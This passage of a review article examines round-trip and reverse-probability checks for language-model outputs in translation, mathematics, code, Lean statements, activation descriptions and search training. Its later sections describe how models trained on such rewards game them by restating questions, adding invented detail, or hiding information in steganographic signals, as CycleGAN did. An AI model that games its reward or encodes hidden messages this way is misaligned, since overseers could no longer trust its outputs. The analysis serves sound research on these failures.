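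Yerram and colleagues tested this on harmful requests that GPT-3.5 had failed to recognise. With a limit of four rejections, the reversed-text model caught 8 of 11 plain requests and 25 of 72 jailbreaks, and it blocked at most 2% of harmless requests. With a limit of two, the ordinary model caught all 11 plain requests and 46 jailbreaks, but it blocked 17% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. The samples were small, and the team didn't run competing defences on them.

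This use of the reverse direction has a clear advantage over scoring for truth because it only requires inferring what request an answer serves, which a reconstructor is good at.

### The false answer that the theory leaves out

Yerram and colleagues prove that reverse scoring removes every wrong answer, but their proof assumes that the forward model's only mistake is to give true answers to similar questions. This assumption matters because their imperfect reverse model would accept other kinds of error.

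The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" isn't a true answer to any question, but it differs by one word from the true answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The reverse model in the theorem confuses answers that differ by one word, so it links the false sentence to the question about Australia's capital and gives it a positive reverse probability. The false sentence is absent from the final answers only because the theorem assumes that the forward model never writes it.

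The experiments don't test the theorem either, because it applies to a model trained with the reverse probability as its reward, while Yerram and colleagues only used that probability to choose among finished replies. They also point out that their tests covered mainly short requests with long answers, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

### Mathematics with LEDOM

Yin and colleagues tested the reverse probability on answers that are objectively right or wrong. They took the larger of their reversed-text models, called LEDOM, and gave it further training on 100,000 solved mathematics problems. Three forward models then wrote several solutions to each test problem, and the program selected the one with the highest value of

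$$P(a \mid q)^{1-\lambda}\,R(q \mid a)^{\lambda}$$

where $R$ is LEDOM's reverse probability. Yin and colleagues call this noisy-channel scoring, but, like the reranking formula of Li and colleagues, it lacks the translation systems' reward for common outputs.

The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems solved. "Usual" means a single solution that the model generates by always picking the most probable next token. The percentages for AMC 2023 imply a set of 40 problems.

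| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems), usual → reranked | AMC 2023 (40 problems), usual → reranked | MATH-500 (500 problems), usual → reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 3 → 4 | 5 → 11 | 210 → 218 |
| QwenMath | 5 → 7 | 22 → 23 | 390 → 404 |
| OpenMath2 | 3 → 5 | 16 → 16 | 320 → 325 |

QwenMath's gain of 6.6 percentage points on AIME, from 16.7% to 23.3%, therefore amounts to two problems. The 15-point gain on AMC amounts to six, but this overstates the effect of reranking. A randomly chosen DeepSeekMath solution was right on about 7.4 problems (18.6%), so choosing by the score solved fewer than four more problems than choosing at random. On GSM8K, a much larger set of grade-school problems, the three models gained between 0.5 and 2.3 points. The score never did worse than the usual method, which suggests a real but small benefit.

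It's hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from the reverse probability, because Yin and colleagues didn't rank the same solutions by forward probability alone. They compared the combined score only with the usual method and random selection, not with majority voting, which needs no second model. They acknowledge that they didn't compare LEDOM with trained verifiers, and point out that those need labelled solutions. The amount of computation is also unclear, because the results table gives 64 solutions per problem and the appendix gives four.

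Yin and colleagues also used the score to select among partial solutions after each step. OpenMath2 then solved 17 AMC problems instead of 16, but two AIME problems instead of three. Yin and colleagues suggest that the program discarded promising solutions too early. A partial solution may also not have used all the conditions of the problem yet, which would lower its reverse probability even if its steps are correct. Yee and colleagues found a similar weakness with unfinished translations.

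### A proposition that assumes its conclusion

Yin and colleagues present a proof that their score penalises hallucinations. They assume that a correct answer $a^*$ and a hallucinated answer $a'$ have about the same forward probability, and that $R(q \mid a') < R(q \mid a^*)$. They conclude that $a^*$ has the higher combined score.

If the forward probabilities are equal, they cancel when we divide one score by the other:

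$$\frac{\text{score}(a^*)}{\text{score}(a')} = \left(\frac{R(q \mid a^*)}{R(q \mid a')}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The ratio is above 1 exactly when the hallucinated answer has the lower reverse probability, so the conclusion only restates the second assumption, which is what needed to be shown. That assumption is probably false for "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

The proof also needs the forward probabilities to be exactly equal. If the hallucinated answer $a'$ has a forward probability 10% higher than that of $a^*$ and a reverse probability 5% lower, then $a'$ scores higher with $\lambda = 1/2$.

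Yin and colleagues recognise that the assumption needs evidence and offer a case study. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again. In the solution with the highest forward probability, she continues from where she stopped, giving a total of 140 minutes. The combined score selects a solution in which she starts again, which correctly gives $40 + 20 + 100 = 160$ minutes.

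The wrong solution overlooks a condition, a mistake that reconstruction should catch, unlike a wrong sum. One example can't show how often real errors come from overlooking a condition.

### Relevance, completeness or truth

The table groups the gains by the property the evidence best supports. The last column gives a bad output that could still score well on the measure used.

| Use | Measure | Main gain | Bad output that could do well |
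|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Similarity to a human translation | Completeness | A fluent translation with one wrong number |
| Dialogue | Preference for specific replies | Relevance | An invented age |
| Questions about a passage | Match with the passage's answer | Relevance | An error copied from the passage |
| Document search | Finding the required articles | Relevance | None on this test, but a false article could rank high elsewhere |
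| Choosing chatbot replies | GPT-4's preference | Probably relevance and completeness | A persuasive false reply |
| Finding supporting sentences | Similarity to the summary | Relevance | A sentence that contradicts the summary |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | Truth, perhaps through completeness | A right answer reached by faulty reasoning |

The filter for harmful requests doesn't fit any of the three, since it identifies the purpose of an answer and doesn't judge its quality.

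Only the mathematics results measure truth without a supplied text, and they don't show which kinds of error the score removed. Researchers could find out by classifying the errors in the wrong solutions that reranking replaced with correct ones, as Xue and colleagues did with ChatGPT's mistakes. If nearly all of those solutions had overlooked or invented a condition, the score would have improved truth by improving completeness. If many contained only a wrong calculation, LEDOM would be detecting errors that reconstruction alone should miss.

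## Can it test whether code, formal statements and explanations are faithful?

A round trip can test faithfulness well when the final comparison is strict and doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The outputs in this section, like translations, are meant to carry the content of their source, so losing some of it is a fault. Running a program's tests can expose one wrong symbol in rebuilt code, but the distance between two vectors barely changes when a description contains a false claim.

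### Code

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, tested models by having them describe code and then rebuild it:

1. A model describes a passage of working code in at most 128 characters.
2. The program deletes the passage and puts the description in its place as a comment.
3. The same model sees the comment and the surrounding code, and writes a replacement.
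4. The program runs the unit tests, small automatic checks that programmers write to confirm that software behaves as intended. The round trip succeeds if every test passes.

They made three descriptions of each passage and reported the average success rate.

Unit tests provide an outside standard, which question similarity lacks. Someone who knew what the code should do wrote them, and the computer runs them without using the model. Replacement code can pass with different names and a different structure, but a single wrong sign can make it fail.

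Text similarity is a poor check even for code. In a related experiment on editing, Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of edits exactly and the smaller Gemini Nano 2 reproduced 5.2%. Their BLEU scores, which measure text similarity, were almost the same (73.7 and 72.3) because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged.

Across seven models, round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with ordinary scores on both HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and ARCADE, a set of data analysis tasks. The table shows HumanEval results for four of the models. For the last column, the researchers replaced the description with the uninformative comment "TODO: Implement."

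| Model | Ordinary score | Round trip | Round trip without a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

The correlation is better evidence about coding ability than about the descriptions. Both scores depend on writing code from instructions, so a model that is good at this will tend to score well on both. The last column helps separate coding skill from describing skill. Gemini Nano 2's descriptions added less than four points, because the surrounding code already revealed most of what the model needed. A function named `is_palindrome`, for example, hardly needs a description. This is a form of leakage, but from the context instead of the description.

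A successful round trip shows that the description and the surrounding code were together enough to produce code that passes the tests. It doesn't check behaviour that the tests don't cover, or catch false remarks that don't affect the rebuilt code, such as a claim that the original is the fastest possible version. The description may even be a copy of the code. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely in ordinary models, but their 128-character limit wouldn't prevent it for short passages.

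### Formal statements

Language models increasingly translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement expresses the intended theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that many mistranslations compile, meaning Lean accepts them as well-formed.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 percentage points of the 29.5-point gap.

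Back-translation is one way to look for such errors. A model that sees only the Lean code writes the statement in ordinary language, and a judge, usually another model, compares it with the original. *FMC* (2025) describes a system that does this for competition problems, using DeepSeek-R1 to translate back. The system is meant to catch errors such as missing conditions, incorrect assumptions and wrong goals.

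In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the judge decides whether the back-translation and the textbook statement imply each other, which is a more exact task than rating similarity. If they do, the Lean version gets the top score of 3. If only the back-translation implies the textbook statement, the Lean version is stronger than the original and gets an acceptable 2. If the back-translation doesn't imply the textbook statement, the Lean version normally gets 1.

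This catches small changes that a similarity score could miss. Suppose a theorem covers all whole numbers and the Lean version covers only even ones. The back-translation differs from the theorem by only a word or two, but it doesn't imply the theorem, so the score is 1.

A missing condition has the opposite effect. Every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, but a Lean version that leaves out "continuous" makes a stronger claim, which is false. Applied literally, the rule would give this version a 2. That is harmless if Lean has also accepted a proof, because a false statement can't have one. But in a collection of unproved problems, the faulty version could go unnoticed.

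Detection rates for back-translation on its own are hard to find. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which a check of meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that Lean had accepted. That figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were correct or how many errors the check missed.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the translations improve. *Beyond Compilation* also examined translations by the recent models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with the older GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations. A closer review of the 54 it rejected found real errors in only four.

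Some errors probably slip through because Lean's symbols don't always have their usual meaning. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns its judges that subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0 in Lean, and that division by 0 gives 0. Take the theorem that no positive whole numbers $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$x^2 - 2y^2 = 0$$

which is equivalent to saying that the square root of 2 is irrational. If the Lean version uses natural numbers, it is false. With $x = y = 1$, the left side is $1 - 2$, and Lean evaluates this as 0. A model that reads the minus sign in the usual way would translate the Lean version back into the exact theorem, and the judge would find nothing wrong. The literal German translation of "Do you often feel blue?" passes for the same reason. Instructing the back-translator to spell out Lean's conventions might expose the mistake.

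A good match therefore shows that a reader who saw only the formal statement arrived at the intended theorem, but not that the reader interpreted the symbols as Lean does.

### Explanations of verification certificates

Verification software can produce a certificate, a machine-checkable record showing that a system meets or violates a requirement. A certificate might list the steps by which a payment process can reach a forbidden state. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small neural network to explain certificates in English, and another to rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone. An ordinary program then compares the facts in the two certificates. An explanation passes if every fact in the rebuilt certificate is also in the original.

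An explanation can fail the check because of a single error. Of the 42 explanations that failed, 33 led to only one wrong fact, such as a step in the wrong part of a process. InterrogateLLM, by contrast, accepted a complete film cast with one invented actor.

On 420 certificates about financial regulation, 90.0% of the networks' explanations passed, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of large language models. But the networks had an advantage, because the program could choose among 37 settings for generating the text. For some types of certificate, it tried them all and kept the explanation from which the second network recovered the most of the original. So the same comparison was used both to help select the explanations and to grade them. With the best single setting, only 61.7% passed, less than for the best pair of language models, which had one attempt per certificate.

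Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations because the second network sometimes fails on good ones. When they gave it correct reference explanations, 3.6% failed the check. But the figure would be a lower bound only if unfaithful explanations never passed, and they acknowledge that the second network might rebuild the right certificate from an ambiguous text.

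Passing means that the second network found no wrong steps or structure in the explanation. An explanation can omit steps and still pass. Under the rule as written, even an empty rebuilt certificate would pass, though a separate coverage score would reveal this. The check also can't test claims that have no place in a certificate, such as a remark about how serious a violation is. Staff who manage these processes found the explanations understandable, but Rodriguez and colleagues leave a formal human evaluation to future work.

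### Descriptions of a model's activations

As a language model reads, it represents each token internally as an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put these vectors into words. One model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. Another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ is close to the original $h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

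$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can help trace a model's errors to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested, long before the reply began, that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

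However, many specific claims are false. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, claims about people or other named things 28%, and claims about details 24%.

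Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. A different training reward limited the increase, but 61% to 73% of the claims were still contradicted or unsupported.

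A claim without support in the text could still be true of the activation, because a model may represent things the text doesn't mention. This doesn't excuse claims that plainly contradict the text. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered three incompatible names, all wrong.

Zhang and Turner show that the score depends little on whether the claims are true. They began training one autoencoder with deliberately false descriptions and another with normal ones. The final scores were 0.68 and 0.70, but only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. One possible reason, which resembles leakage, is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about that word matters most for reconstruction.

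In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Rewording the descriptions did little damage, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the descriptions' general subject.

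*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstruction from the original description was compared with reconstructions from eight descriptions of other conversations, and it was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. When the original was compared with versions of itself in which one claim had been made false, its reconstruction was closer only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 13 points.

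In one example, the original contained nine claims, and the false version changed "trademark" to "copyright". The table shows how much, on average, such changes increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations.

| Change to the description | Is it still true? | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| One claim made false | No | 0.06° |
| Light rewording | Yes | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | No | 23.86° |

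The false claim did less harm than harmless rewording, and its effect was tiny beside the error of about 22° that was there already.

This experiment assumes that the original descriptions were true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model were contradicted or unsupported. If a claim was already false before it was altered, the test wasn't comparing a true version with a false one, so 60.2% may understate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones.

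*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, not whether any particular claim in it is true. Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change a model's internal state and observe what the model does. In an earlier experiment of this kind, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

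Such an intervention is like a unit test for code, because it checks the description against something outside it, the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check a description suggesting that Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the activation influenced the choice of rhyme, but testing that one claim took a separate experiment.

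## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check?

Training on a reconstruction score can improve a model's outputs, but the score tends to rise faster than the quality, partly because outputs become easier to reverse without getting better. The clearest figures come from machine translation, where researchers were already using round-trip translation as a reward in 2016.

### Two translators that train each other

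*Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) describes its method as a game between two people. One knows only English and sends a sentence through a machine translator. The other knows only French and can judge whether the translation is natural French, but not whether it is correct, because she never sees the English. She sends it back through a second translator, and the first player compares the result with the original.

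The training program plays the game as follows:

1. The English–French translator writes two candidate translations of an English sentence.
2. A language model trained on French text scores how natural each candidate is.
3. The French–English translator calculates the reverse probability of the English sentence for each candidate.
4. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with $s$ for the sentence and $t$ for the candidate:

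$$r = 0.005\,\log P(t) + 0.995\,\log P(s \mid t)$$

5. The program adjusts the English–French translator so that candidates with high rewards become more probable. It also adjusts the French–English translator so that it gives the original sentence a higher probability.

The game then starts again from a French sentence. Both translators had already learned from human translations, which the program gradually phased out. The table gives BLEU scores for translations into French and for round trips.

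| Human translations used | Training | English to French | English to French and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Ordinary | 29.9 | 39.9 |
| 12 million | Dual learning | 32.1 | 51.8 |
| 1.2 million | Ordinary | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| 1.2 million | Dual learning | 28.7 | 48.9 |

Dual learning clearly improved the translations, but with 1.2 million human translations it added 3.4 points to the translation score and 20.7 to the round-trip score. The resulting system scored 9 points higher on the round trip than the ordinary system trained on all 12 million, so anyone choosing between the two by that score would pick it, even though its French was slightly worse (28.7 against 29.9).

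The adjustment to the return translator probably explains much of the gap. The return translator learns to recover good English from the forward translator's French, including its mistakes. One test sentence mentions a company's "liquefied natural gas schemes". Before dual learning, the forward translator rendered "schemes" as "systèmes". Afterwards it used "régimes", which suits pension schemes but not gas projects. The return translation was "systems" both times, so the round trip did not reveal the change.

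Xia and colleagues proposed using the same method to train question answering and question generation together. But a model has much more freedom when it writes an answer than when it translates, so it has more ways to make the question recoverable.

### Learning to search

An and colleagues' Cycle-Consistent Search avoids some of these ways by rewarding the search for evidence instead of the answer. Suppose a user asks for the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. A good search finds the architect, Adrian Smith, then his birthplace, Chicago, and then its population. The program calculates the reward as follows:

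1. The model searches in several steps, reads up to ten results for each search, and writes an answer.
2. The program deletes the answer from the record.
3. It replaces the names in the search queries with general labels. "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?" becomes a question about the architect of an unnamed location. The search results keep their names.
4. A frozen reconstructor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the edited record and writes the question that seems to have prompted it.
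5. The reward is the cosine between the embeddings of the real and reconstructed questions. The program compares five attempts at each question and makes the better ones more probable.

In symbols, with $\tau$ for the record of the search, $\psi$ for the deletion and masking, and $R$ for the reconstructor, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(q \mid \psi(\tau))\big]$$

which is the score in the lower bound on mutual information. In practice, the cosine replaces the log-probability.

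The table gives average accuracy over seven question sets. The alternatives are a language model that grades each attempt against written criteria and Search-R1, a method that rewards matching the known correct answer.

| Model | Graded by a language model | Reconstruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.580 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.579 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.624 | 0.662 | 0.649 |

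Matching a method that has the correct answers is impressive, but the small differences mean little. Reconstruction's lead of 0.005 on Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions and where reconstruction got five more right. Over the other six sets, reconstruction averages 0.606 and the method with the answers averages 0.607. Reconstruction's advantage over the grading model on Qwen3-32B is also doubtful, because the grading model scored only 0.556 on TriviaQA, where every other trained method except ordinary fine-tuning scored at least 0.87. Without TriviaQA, the grading model leads by 0.636 to 0.623.

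An and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with different parts of the record visible to the reconstructor.

| What the reconstructor sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Queries and results | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and results | 0.606 |

Masking the names made the largest difference, raising accuracy from 0.545 to 0.606. The masked queries also did better than no queries, probably because they still show how the facts in the results fit together. The evidence for removing the final answer is weaker. With the names visible, removing it lowered accuracy slightly, and the researchers didn't test masked queries with the answer left in.

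The reward doesn't depend on the final answer. If the model found the right page about Chicago and then answered "27 million" instead of 2.7 million, it would receive the same reward as for a correct answer. Training would make that wrong answer more probable, because the update applies to everything the model wrote during a rewarded attempt. Accuracy presumably improved because these models can usually read an answer off a good page, so most of their errors came from not finding one.

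Besides guessing the question, the reconstructor checks that the evidence supports the search. It is instructed to write "N/A" if the results are insufficient or contradict the queries, and to use no knowledge of its own. The study has no version without this check, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from it and how much from reconstruction.

The method also did well on open-ended research reports, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded for qualities such as factual grounding and clarity. The two smaller Qwen models scored 14% and 20% higher when trained with reconstruction than with Search-R1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Search-R1, which trains a model to give short answers.

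### Restating the question

A reward that depends on the answer can increase the share of false answers, even if the reconstructor never changes. Yerram and colleagues' formula for the trained model, $P(a \mid q)\,P(q \mid a)^{\alpha}$, gives more weight to answers from which the question is easier to reconstruct, whether or not they are true. A larger $\alpha$ lets training change the model more.

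The table applies it to the earlier example of one false claim worded two ways, assuming that the three replies are the only possible ones. Their reverse probabilities were 0.5 for "Canberra", 0.01 for "Sydney" and close to 1 for the full false sentence.

| | Before training | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| "Sydney" | 14% | Under 1% | Almost 0% |
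| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 14% | 28% | 62% |
| Average reverse probability | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

With $\alpha = 1$, training almost eliminates the bare "Sydney", but the full sentence replaces it and the share of false replies stays at 29%. With $\alpha = 3$, most replies are false, although the average score is the highest so far. If the model sometimes wrote "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training would make that sentence more likely too, but only by the same factor as its false counterpart, because both receive the same reward.

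In real training, the result depends on how the reconstructor uses a question restated in the reply. Wang and colleagues argue that a model gains little by copying the prompt under FLIP, because FLIP's reconstructor draws on the whole reply.

### Adding detail

A model can also make the question easier to reconstruct by adding facts to its answer, whether or not they are true. "Canberra, the capital since 1935" makes the question easier to reconstruct than "Canberra" alone, but the date is wrong, since Parliament moved there in 1927.

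Image captions show how much a reconstruction reward depends on detail. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward* (2025), Bahng, Chan and colleagues had 11 models describe the same photographs. A fixed image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, drew a new picture from each caption, and the caption whose picture looked more like the original won the comparison. In the paper's examples, the winning captions are detailed and the losing ones are short and vague.

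That preference is often sensible, because detailed descriptions tend to be more useful. But the score matched human preferences in only 58.6% of comparisons on one set of detailed captions and 61.2% on another, where guessing would give 50%. A false detail barely lowers the score if it hardly changes the picture. For instance, a caption could give a dog the wrong name without affecting the drawing.

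Bahng and colleagues then trained a separate model on about 398,000 of these comparisons to predict the winner without drawing anything. It agreed with people more often than the original score did, at 63.9% and 65.6%. A single drawing depends partly on luck, and learning from many comparisons presumably averages this out. Averaging the score over several drawings of one caption also helped, but the gains tapered off at about five drawings, and the averaged score never matched the trained model.

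### Sharing the reconstructor's errors

If the answering model and the reconstructor both associate Sydney with the question about Australia's capital, the reward will favour "Sydney". Training then makes the error harder to find by other means. If a model answers "Sydney" 30% of the time, anyone can detect its uncertainty by asking several times. This no longer works once the model is trained to answer "Sydney" every time.

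Rewarding agreement between several answers has the same problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues, in *R-C2*, point out that voting amplifies errors when the majority is wrong. They propose an alternative for models that handle both images and text. The model infers a query from its answer, switches from the image to a text version of the same content, or vice versa, and answers the query again. The reward depends on whether the two answers agree.

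This should expose a mistake that occurs in only one format, such as misreading a number in a chart. It's less likely to expose a false belief that the model holds in both formats.

### Hiding the question in the answer

A model can also put the question into its output in a form that only the reconstructor can use. The best-known case involves CycleGAN, the image model that turned horses into zebras in photographs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Two more networks, called discriminators, penalised outputs that didn't look like real maps or photographs.

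The photographs reconstructed from the maps matched the originals almost perfectly, even though the maps seemed to lack the necessary detail. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in exactly the right places. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found fine variations in areas that had looked blank.

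Several tests confirmed that the network was storing the photograph in these variations:

- Changing the map's pixels by about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, altered the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did.
- Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Smooth changes over larger areas had little effect, so the part of the map that people can see contributed little to the reconstruction.

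This happened because maps leave out roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs correspond to one map. To earn the reward, the network still had to recover the exact photograph, so it had to put the missing information somewhere.

The return network adapted too. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues describe this as cooperation between the two networks, although nobody designed them to share a code.

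Different questions can have the same correct answer. "1969" is the year of the Moon landing, Woodstock, Concorde's first flight and the release of *Abbey Road*. A reward for recovering the exact question would reinforce any feature of the output that helped the reconstructor tell these questions apart, regardless of what it meant to a reader. If the model and reconstructor trained together, "1969" with a full stop could come to mean the Moon landing and "In 1969" Woodstock. This code would work equally well if the model gave a wrong year, such as 1492.

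### Making hidden signals useless

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found hidden signals in three image-translation methods and tested two defences. One adds slight random noise to the translated image before translating it back, which destroys a faint signal. The other adds a discriminator that is given the original and the reconstruction together and trained to distinguish which is real.

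They tried the defences on scenes from a video game, which the network had to turn into maps with one colour for each type of object, such as road, car or building. In one case, CycleGAN coloured a car as a mixture of building and tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly.

To measure hidden information, researchers replaced each pixel in the map with the nearest permitted colour, which removes faint signals and leaves the visible labels almost unchanged. They then measured how much the error of the reconstructed scene increased.

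| Method | Accuracy of the map | Increase in error after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.240 | 9.2 |
| CycleGAN with the additional discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 |
| MUNIT, another image model, with a round-trip penalty | 0.126 | 2.5 |
| Training on correct pairs | 0.404 | Not applicable |

Both defences removed much of the hidden information, but they hardly improved the maps. The noise closed only about 8% of the accuracy gap between CycleGAN and a model trained on correct pairs. MUNIT's maps seem to have contained the least hidden information, yet they were less accurate than those from any version of CycleGAN.

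Bashkirova and colleagues also found the problem in a task where translation didn't need to lose any information. They trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose, against the same background. The network was again highly sensitive to noise, and adding noise during training reduced its translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. Having the same amount of information on both sides may therefore not be enough to prevent hidden signals.

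For text, the nearest equivalent to cleaning the image would be to have another model reword each answer before it goes to the reconstructor. This should destroy a code based on punctuation or synonyms but leave in a restated question or an invented detail, because a good rewording preserves both.

### Mixed languages

A reward based on similar meaning can also favour text that no reader wants. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its output and of a reference translation. The training didn't involve a round trip, but a reconstruction score that compares embeddings could have the same weakness.

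The embedding model gives similar vectors to Tibetan and Chinese sentences with the same meaning, so a sentence that mixes the two languages may score well. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for using only the correct script, which a simple program can check. Without this reward, the model being trained frequently mixed the two languages.

Their figures only partly support this explanation. With a reward that combined BLEU, embeddings and the script check, the average similarity to the reference was 0.618. Without the script check it was 0.231, far below the model's 0.559 before reinforcement learning. If mixed text had easily earned high similarity scores, similarity should have stayed high while quality fell. The figures show that training went badly wrong without the check, but not that the mixed sentences earned high rewards.

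### Recovering only one part

Some of these problems arise because the reward requires the whole question to be recoverable. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of good outputs that this requirement penalises. The answer "8" could belong to countless arithmetic problems, and a correct German translation of "the quick brown fox" might translate back into English as "the fast brown fox".

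*DuPO* instead divides the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and an unknown part $x_u$. The model has to recover only $x_u$, using its output $y$ and the known part:

$$(y, x_k) \mapsto \hat{x}_u$$

The reward is higher the closer $\hat{x}_u$ is to $x_u$. For a sum $A + B = C$, the program hides $B$ and checks whether the model recovers it by computing $C - A$. This turns FOBAR's hidden-number check into a training reward. The model gains little by restating the problem, because the backward step already includes most of it. A numerical answer also leaves little room for extra detail.

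The results in mathematics are strong. She and colleagues compared the method with training on correct answers to the same problems, using the base version of Qwen3-4B. After 600 steps, both methods reached about 35% accuracy. In a separate run, the share of training problems the model solved rose from 15% to 57%, and its accuracy on the AMC 2023 contest rose from 20% to 70%. The improvement in the reward therefore carried over to problems outside the training set.

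The method depends on choosing a number to hide that leaves the backward problem solvable, with only one possible value for that number. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics contests with and without a filter for these conditions.

| Model | Before training | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% |

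Removing the filter eliminated more than two thirds of the gain for Qwen3-4B. The reward can still favour a wrong answer if the model misreads the problem the same way in both directions, as in the example of Rebecca's bananas.

The method also works for translation. Across 756 language pairs, it raised a 7-billion-parameter translation model's score from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. This is better evidence of improvement than a higher round-trip score would be, because COMET compares the output with a human translation and is separate from the round-trip reward.

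### How well the remedies work

Masking has the best direct evidence for text, which comes from the search experiment. It works there because the names masked in the queries also appear in the search results, so the question can still be reconstructed after a good search. With a short answer such as "Canberra", the name appears nowhere else, so masking it would leave nothing to check.

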